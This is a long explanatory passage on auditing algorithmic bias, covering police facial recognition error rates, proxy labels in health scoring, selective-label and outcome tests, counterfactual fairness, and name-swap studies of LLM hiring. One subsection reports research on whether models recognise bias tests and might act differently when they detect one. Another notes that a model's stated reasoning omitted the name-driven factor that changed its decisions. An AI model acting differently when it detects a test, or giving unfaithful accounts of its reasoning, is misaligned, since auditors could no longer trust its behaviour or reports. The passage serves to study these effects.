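UK police use retrospective facial recognition to compare a photo of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The search returns a list of candidates for officers to check. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test, commissioned by the Home Office, of the Cognitec software used for these searches.

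The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers who had reported their own ethnicity. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and some were police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photo of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, it contained no photo of the volunteer, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

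| Threshold | Correct matches found, everyone | False positives, Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
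| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Black women had by far the highest false positive rate at every threshold that produced any false positives. Grouping the results by race alone would have hidden this, because the rate for Black men at the 0.80 threshold was only 0.4%.

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap between the error rates for Black and white women from 57 percentage points to 10, but it raises the ratio between them from about 5 to about 100. The gap is the right measure for a risk assessor who wants to know how many more people the software wrongly lists. The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise, because the 0.1% rate for white women has a standard error of 0.1 points. The gap at that threshold is clearly above zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points.

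That interval is wide because the test included only 60 Black women, with about ten searches each. If the searches were independent, the standard error for their 9.9% would be about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports 2.6, presumably because photos of the same woman tend to produce the same error.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but missed more of the people it should have found. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. Raising the threshold therefore replaced a difference between groups in false positives with a difference in missed matches, although a missed match harms a crime victim more than the person in the photo.

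A false positive directly harms the person whose custody picture appears on the list, not the person in the search photo. The two usually belong to the same group, so the mix of people police search for affects who gets listed. The National Physical Laboratory reweighted its results at 0.70 to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up 1% of those arrests but 9% of the false top candidates after reweighting. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false top candidates.

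Two features of the test limit what it can show about real searches. The photos were mostly sharp, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, while police often have only a blurred image. The real database is also over 100 times larger than the test's. At a threshold of 0.85, the overall false positive rate in the test was 0.2%. Under the formula above, it would be about 19% with 19 million photos of the same demographic mix. This is only a rough guide because the actual mix is different, but it shows why a rate near zero in the test may be much higher in a larger database.

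The laboratory's definition of "equitable" is also generous. A system can qualify if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At 0.85, the rates of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women met that condition. As in other tests, the lack of a significant gap doesn't show that the true gap is small.

### What the police did with the result

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, when an earlier review by the laboratory found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Its documents show that the share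 of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

This drop doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because the published figures don't separate the missing candidates who were the right person from those who were not. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only about 7 points, but the loss would probably be larger with blurred photos. Forces could have found out how many useful leads they lost by following up a sample of the candidates that the higher threshold removed.

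The police and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2025), said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* that it had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing.

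Cognitec responded that the police were using an old version of its software. It told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office had already bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the new software with the same volunteers and found a range of thresholds at which it made no errors for any group.

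That is a much better result, but a test that produces a perfect score is too easy to reveal any remaining differences. Some differences appeared at thresholds outside that range. At a very strict setting, the software found 95% of Black men and 90% of Black women. With harder photos, the range that works for everyone may be narrower or may not exist.

In November 2026, a police inspectorate report found that the police search algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. Some users had uploaded blurred photos or photos with several faces, and some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead and not evidence. Earlier that month, the government promised a new law and an independent watchdog in the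 Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### A health model that predicted the wrong outcome

In most fields, the outcome label is a substitute for what people care about, as arrests were for crime in the COMPAS data. The best-known example comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial score, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

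The model predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the model looked fair when judged on cost. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the patients' health and found that, at the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

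Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Suppose, to simplify, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of treatment for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A predicted cost of $8,000 then corresponds to four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. Both predictions are correct, so checking them against actual costs will never reveal that the Black patient is sicker.

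Counting chronic conditions has a similar weakness, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. So the team also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients tended to have more severe high blood pressure and diabetes, among other conditions. These measurements exist only for patients who were tested, but they don't depend on a doctor's judgment in the same way.

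The choice of label had a large effect on who would get help. When the researchers trained a new model to predict cost, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black. The share was 26.7% when they trained a model on the same data to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The developer of the commercial score confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced this excess by 84%.

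Cost was the wrong label for this programme because the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care. It would be a reasonable label for an insurer that only wanted to forecast its budget. An assessor can look for a mismatch between the label and the purpose of the decision by taking people with equal scores and comparing them on a second outcome closer to that purpose.

Later research found that expert judgments can also be poor labels. Black patients often report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, 2021) trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays. Radiologists' standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's prediction accounted for 43%. The X-rays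 contained signs of painful damage that the grade did not capture, so a model trained to copy the radiologists would have missed them too.

When a model is trained on a poor substitute for the outcome of interest, adding data can make its predictions of that outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider models that use arrest as a substitute for crime. Adding a person's neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest because police patrol some areas more heavily. If people in those areas are no more likely to commit crimes, the neighbourhood data can make the model worse at predicting crime. A developer who checks accuracy only against arrests will keep the data and report an improvement.

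### Outcomes that nobody observes

The selective labels problem directly affects error rates. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. To calculate the share of creditworthy applicants it approved, the bank needs to know how many of the 400 it refused would have repaid. The share could be anywhere from 57% (540 out of 940), if all of them would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have.

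Fraud records can be even more misleading, because an agency may record everyone it never investigated as honest. If it investigates only the people its model flags, the records will contain no missed fraud. The model will then appear to catch all the fraud in every group, however much it misses.

Estimating the missing outcomes from similar people whose outcomes are known often fails because decision-makers know things that aren't in the data. A loan officer might approve an applicant with a low score after seeing a letter from a new employer. Approved applicants with low scores will then be more likely to repay than refused applicants with identical records.

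### The outcome test and its flaw

The outcome test avoids the problem of missing labels by including only people whose outcomes are known. For police searches or fraud investigations, it compares the hit rate (precision) of each group. The UK's welfare department has compared hit rates for one of its fraud models.

The reasoning behind the test seems sound. If an agency finds fraud in 40% of its investigations in one group and 24% in another, it appears to investigate the second group on weaker evidence. For loans, a lower rate suggests a stricter standard instead. If female borrowers default less often than male borrowers, the bank appears to require stronger applications from women.

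The flaw is that a hit rate averages over everyone flagged, including people far above the threshold. Suppose an agency investigates anyone with at least a 15% risk of fraud, whichever group they belong to, and each flagged person's risk is either 20% or 60%:

| | Flagged at 20% risk | Flagged at 60% risk | Expected fraud cases | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 40% |
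| Group B | 90 | 10 | 18 + 6 = 24 | 24% |

The agency applies the same rule to everyone, but the test suggests it is harsher on group B. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem because the comparison includes people who are not at the margin of the decision.

Equal hit rates can be just as misleading. Suppose the agency lowers its threshold to 5% for group B only, and in a new set of cases flags 40 members of that group with a 10% risk and 60 with a 60% risk. The expected number of fraud cases is 4 + 36 = 40, so group B now has the same hit rate as group A. But the agency now investigates people with a 10% risk only if they belong to group B.

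An organisation that keeps its scores can avoid most of this problem by comparing people just above the threshold. Outsiders who see only the decisions can't make that comparison. A narrow band also contains fewer people, so a difference must be larger for the test to detect it.

The plain outcome test is still useful. *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that a tester who checks only the threshold takes the spread of risk in each group for granted. A difference in hit rates can lead the tester to ask why more people in one group are far from the threshold, and the reason may be unfair treatment at an earlier stage.

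### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable way to fill in missing outcomes is to collect them for a random sample of the cases that would normally have none. A welfare agency can investigate a random sample of the claimants its model didn't flag, and a bank can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. The agency can then estimate how much fraud the model misses, and the bank can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. Neither estimate requires assumptions about why the model didn't flag a claimant or why it rejected an applicant.

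Random audits require many investigations when the outcome is rare. If 2% of unflagged claimants commit fraud, investigating 1,000 of them will find about 20 cases and subject about 980 honest people to an investigation. The 95% interval for the fraud rate would run from about 1.1% to 2.9%. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 2% in one group from 3% in another would take about 3,800 investigations per group. In other settings, random decisions can do more harm. A bank that lent at random would lose money on bad loans, and borrowers who defaulted would suffer too. A court could not reasonably release dangerous defendants at random. *Testing discrimination in practice* therefore describes such experiments as ethically troubling and rare.

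Differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace part of an experiment. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses courts where cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%. The tester uses the model to choose which of the lenient judge's released defendants to detain, until 70% of that judge's original caseload remains free. The tester knows the outcomes for everyone in this smaller group and can compare the group's failure rate with the stricter judge's. The method can't evaluate a model that would release more than 90% of defendants, and splitting one judge's cases by race may leave too few for a useful comparison.

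The threshold test deals with the flaw in the outcome test. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) developed it for police searches. The analyst assumes that risk in each group follows a curve of a particular mathematical form and that police search everyone whose risk is above a threshold. The share of the group above the threshold must then equal the search rate, and the average risk of those people must equal the hit rate.

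Many combinations of curve and threshold could fit one police department's figures. The analyst narrows them down by combining data from many departments and assuming that a driver's group and the local area affect risk separately. Using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, Simoiu and colleagues estimated that police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. They also found that the simple outcome test could give misleading results in practice. The threshold test needs no new searches, but its result depends on the assumed curves, and nobody can observe the risk of drivers whom police didn't search.

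When none of these methods is possible, a sensitivity analysis can show how much a conclusion depends on the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank that approved 600 applicants also assessed 1,000 people from a second group, approving 400, of whom 360 repaid. The tester tries different assumptions about the people it refused:

| Would have repaid, refused in first group | Would have repaid, refused in second group | Creditworthy applicants approved, first group | Creditworthy applicants approved, second group |
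|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 69% | 67% |
| 60% | 27% | 69% | 69% |

If refused applicants in both groups were equally likely to repay, the bank approved creditworthy people in the second group much less often. The gap disappears only if the repayment rate among refused applicants was 60% in the first group and about 27% in the second. Because the bank refused a larger share of the second group, the people it refused there may include more who would have repaid, which makes the 27% rate less plausible. A sensitivity analysis is easy to run, but it can't show which assumption about repayment is correct. If plausible assumptions lead to different conclusions, the bank will have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and record whether they repay.

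## Experiments that change only the applicant's identity

A paired-profile test doesn't require knowing who would have repaid the loan or done the job well, because the two applications in each pair differ only in a signal of the applicant's identity, such as a name.

### Field experiments on employers

Researchers used this method on people long before they used it on models. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* traces randomised audits back to studies from 1968 and 1979. Most researchers now send emails under names that signal the sender's race.

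In the best-known example, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the callback gap in that experiment at 2.1 points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* puts it at 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation.

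*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that social scientists widely regard such studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. They can still give misleading results if the people under study realise they are being tested. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* describes an experiment in which researchers sent the same recipients more than one message from an uncommon minority group. Some recipients realised they were being tested, and the measured discrimination shrank.

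### When changing the record finds nothing

A conventional model calculates its score from columns in a table, so a tester can copy an applicant's row, change the entry for race and run both rows. If the model doesn't use that column, the two scores will always be identical, so the test can't show whether the model uses stand-ins for race, such as neighbourhood or school.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical car insurer to illustrate the problem. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

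Some made-up numbers show what happens. Let each driver's red-car score equal their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to group B. A group B driver with an aggression of 2 then has a red-car score of 3. The insurer could use either of two pricing rules:

| Pricing rule | Actual premium | If only the race record changes | If race and its effect on car choice change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per red-car point | $300 | $300 | $200 |
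| $100 per red-car point, minus $100 for group B | $200 | $300 | $200 |

A test that changes only the record gives the wrong answer for both rules. It shows no problem with the first rule, which overcharges group B, but shows a $100 gap in the second, which charges every driver for aggression alone. The second rule does use race openly, however, which invites a legal complaint of disparate treatment.

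### Counterfactual fairness

The last column of the table applies the definition that Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership affects everything else in the record:

1. Use the person's record to estimate the background factors that group membership doesn't cause, such as aggression.
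2. Change the person's group in the causal model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group, and then the prediction.

In symbols, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

Here A is the person's group, X is the rest of the record, and Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction after setting the group to a′ and letting the consequences follow. Some authors use the term differently. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as changing the protected characteristic while keeping all other attributes constant, which is the middle test in the insurance table. Readers of a claim that a model is "counterfactually fair" should check which test the tester ran.

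Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on the records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. A model that left out race and sex still changed its predictions when they changed a student's race in the causal model. They then built a predictor from an estimated background factor they called "knowledge". This predictor met the definition, and its typical error was about 4% larger.

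Whether a model counts as counterfactually fair depends on the causal model used to test it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't confirm the causal model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm that meets the definition also has equal selection rates, and that any algorithm with equal selection rates can meet the definition after a trivial change. Silva (2024), one of the definition's original proposers, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that for any model with equal selection rates, a critic can construct a causal explanation that fits the data and makes the model unfair. This reply distinguishes the definition from equal selection rates, but it also implies that two auditors with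 the same data could reach opposite verdicts by making different causal assumptions.

### Whether race can change while all else stays fixed

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the idea of measuring the effect of race on otherwise identical people. If history and institutions created racial categories, race shapes how people interpret everything else about a person, so two applicants can't be the same except for race. An experiment by Gaddis, which Webster (2025) reports in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, shows how this might work in hiring. Black graduates of Harvard, Stanford and Duke received only as many callbacks as white graduates of much less selective universities, so the employers did not treat the same degree as the same qualification.

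Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the objection to causal models. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap arose because more women applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram treats choice of department as an effect of sex, which an analyst can hold fixed or let vary. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many such "effects" are part of what it means socially to be a woman, so an analyst can't change one without changing the other.

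Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that résumé experiments change a signal from which the employer infers the applicant's race, not the race itself. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know whether this employer would have called them back if the signal had been different, not what would have happened after a whole life as a member of another race, in which they might never have applied. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving someone's race often involves perceiving other relevant features, so even the perception is hard to isolate.

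Weinberger's reply is sufficient for tests of models as long as the tester claims no more than the reply supports. If the tester changes only a name and the model's decisions shift systematically, the name caused the shift. It is less certain what the name conveys, since names also signal education, income and citizenship. The test also can't show how earlier discrimination affected the qualifications on the résumé, because it holds them fixed.

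### Fourteen models and one yes-or-no question

A language model reads the whole application, including the name, so changing only the name tests whether it affects the model's answer. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 entry-level US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, one candidate at a time.

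GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. Those pairs can't show which group it favours. In the other 1,396, known as discordant pairs, it accepted only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. McNemar's test uses just these two numbers:

1. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.
2. If the names made no systematic difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, giving about 698 of each kind.
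3. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 = 185.6. Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers.
4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in only about 5% of samples, so a value of 185.6 is overwhelming evidence of a gap.

Pairing makes the test more precise because each candidate's qualifications cancel out. The researchers would have needed nearly three times as many unpaired applications to measure the gap equally well. The four pairs for each job are not fully independent, but allowing for this changed none of the main conclusions.

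None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, seven of them by enough to survive a correction for multiple comparisons, and four showed no significant gap. These are five of the 14:

| Model | Released | Gap in points (positive favours white names) | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
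| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |

The last column shows that GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, even though it had no significant average gap. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect of zero is compatible with strong discrimination against half of the people and in favour of the other half. The different answers may have had more to do with particular names than with race. Pairs with two different white names would help to settle that, but the study had none.

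Comparing GPT-3.5-turbo's gap with the smaller gap of 1.6 points found among human employers, as Gao and colleagues do, makes the model look worse than it should. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.98. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, where employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten, the ratio was about 0.67.

The results for men and women followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models to behave well may explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their comparison over time starts from a single model.

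### Five models and three question formats

How a model treats different groups might also depend on how the tester asks the question. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

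The experiment used 12 profiles in each field and presented each one under 40 names. The models rated a single application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. Comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men, gave 36 contrasts across the three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some ratings favoured Black applicants. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

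Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis could detect them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the interval for the last included zero. The method can therefore detect moderate disparities, but the disputed ones are small. A more informative equivalence test, on a larger hiring sample, ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as 0.067 positions, the largest that the aid benchmark had reported for any group. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

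A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic effect on the rankings. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups, although the study can't establish that the effect of position is larger. An employer should still randomise the order, because if a system lists candidates alphabetically and surnames differ between groups, an advantage for those at the top could become a disparity between groups.

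### Whether models recognise the test

In some of the rankings, the four applications were identical except for the applicant's name, which is the easiest form of the test to recognize. The models ranked all four equally every time. Vohra and Ravikiran then showed each model its request again in a new session and asked what it was for. The models identified it as a fairness or bias test in 100% of cases when choosing from a list of answers, and in 89% when answering in their own words.

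The models also gave equal ranks whenever the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described 89% of those requests as bias tests too. Equal ranks are the correct answer for identical applications, so they don't establish that the models hid a preference because they had spotted the test. The transparent version therefore can't show how a model would treat these candidates in an ordinary ranking.

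Vohra and Ravikiran disguised other rankings by mixing stronger and weaker profiles and balancing the names across them. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of these rankings as bias tests. When they chose from a list, they identified 70%, but they also chose that answer for 74% of rankings with no demographic contrast, so the list probably suggested it. The 2% figure includes only tests that the models reported when asked, and they might have detected others without reporting them.

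Disguising a test makes it easier to get wrong. In one of the study's checks, with a reworded instruction, Black applicants' average rating was 0.42 points lower than white applicants'. The Black names had ended up on weaker applications, whose average rating under the original wording was 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. The gap disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran gave every application the same mix of names.

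### How far the two studies conflict

Gao and colleagues found clear gaps in most of their models, while Vohra and Ravikiran found none in theirs. Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both studies, and the results are compatible even for that model. Gao and colleagues estimated that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged yes-or-no hiring decisions over five models, and their test could reliably detect only average gaps of at least 0.467 points. If Qwen had a gap of 1.04 points and the other four had none, the average would be 0.21 points, which is below that threshold.

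The number of profiles matters even more. Across all five models, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 yes-or-no decisions on hiring applications with Black names, so each decision accounts for 0.17 points. The gap they measured was 0.2 points, or about one decision. For these 12 profiles, the name hardly ever changed the answer. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is borderline, and a set of 12 may contain few borderline applications. The floor of 0.467 points is therefore accurate for these profiles but probably too optimistic for a new set. Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of candidate and job, which gave names many more chances to affect the result.

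Ratings can show a preference too weak to change a decision. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on average, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092, and Qwen's ratings leaned the same way. Together, the two studies suggest that recent models respond only slightly to names in short, plain prompts, and that any preference more often favours Black applicants. Models recognising the test probably doesn't explain much of this. Gao and colleagues showed the models one candidate at a time, and when Vohra and Ravikiran did the same, no model described the request as a bias test in its own words.

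### More realistic prompts

Real screening systems give a model much more information than these prompts did. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no gap in interview rates. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

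Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed those statements. Other changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex in those cases.

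Removing names from résumés didn't eliminate the bias either. Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those of Georgetown and Emory. The colleges also differ in reputation, so this alone doesn't prove that race was the reason. But the researchers had used separate prompts to locate patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex. Neutralising these patterns greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that it arose partly because the models inferred race from the college.

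### When more than the name changes

Keita and colleagues appear to have found the opposite result when comparing men and women. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model's average estimate was higher for men's versions than for women's, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

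The work history, education and skills were identical, but the descriptions were not. A man's résumé might call him "decisive" and a woman's might call her "empathetic". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of description. The table shows how much each change raised the estimate of four models in the ordinary recruiter role:

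| Model | Male instead of female name, title and pronouns | Male-coded instead of female-coded words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

In the expert role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama, while the descriptive words affected all four models. Much of the original gap therefore came from the wording. Whether that counts as bias depends on why real résumés differ. If women tend to describe themselves as empathetic and a model recommends lower pay for applicants who do, women are disadvantaged, but a test that changed only names would not detect this.

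Separating the effect of the name from that of the wording also removes an apparent conflict over GPT-4o-mini. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured women for phone screens by 1.85 points, while its salary estimates in the main experiment favoured men. With the wording held fixed, the effect of the name on salary leaned slightly towards women. For other models the conflict may be real, since a model could favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. Keita and colleagues didn't test interview decisions, so their results can't show whether this happens.

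### What a null result supports

A paired-profile test that finds no gap supports a narrow conclusion. For this version of the model, this prompt, this question format and these applications, changing this particular signal probably shifts the average decision by less than the detection floor. Several things other than fair treatment can produce the same result:

- **No borderline applications.** When Karvonen and Marks asked for only the top 10% of candidates, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so they had to use an older version for that test.
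- **A weak signal.** Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group of their versions. The models recognised the white versions as white in only 8% of answers, so a comparison with that group means little.
- **Opposite effects.** A model may favour one group for some jobs and another group for others.
- **A model that can't do the task.** Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those that appeared relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

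A result may also stop being true when the model changes. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names by 2.12 points to favouring Black names by 0.61 points in 14 months, and GPT-5.4-mini later showed no significant gap. Two of Meta's Llama models, released four months apart, had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points. Results can differ even more between types of model. Webster cites a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan in which embedding models preferred résumés with white-associated names in 85% of tests. These models measure how closely a résumé matches a job advertisement and don't answer questions about the résumé.

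Not every change affects the results. Vohra and Ravikiran got much the same results when the models submitted decisions through a software function instead of as text. But nobody could have known that in advance, and nobody would have guessed that a paragraph about company culture could create an 11-point gap.

An employer can run its own test fairly cheaply, although the result won't show whether recruiters follow the model's advice. It can take recent applications that scored close to the cut-off, swap the names, and submit them with the same prompt and model version it uses for hiring. It should also remove an essential qualification from some of the applications, because if that doesn't change the model's scores, the test can't provide useful evidence about names. The employer would need to repeat the test whenever it or the vendor changes the model or prompt.

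## How results change when a model is put to use

Amsterdam tested a model for selecting welfare applications before launch, found that it disadvantaged migrants, and largely corrected the bias. In live use, the model disadvantaged different groups, and the city abandoned it. Enough of the work is public to test some explanations for why the bias changed.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening, hoping to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger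 share of them.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* also lists family composition among the data. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

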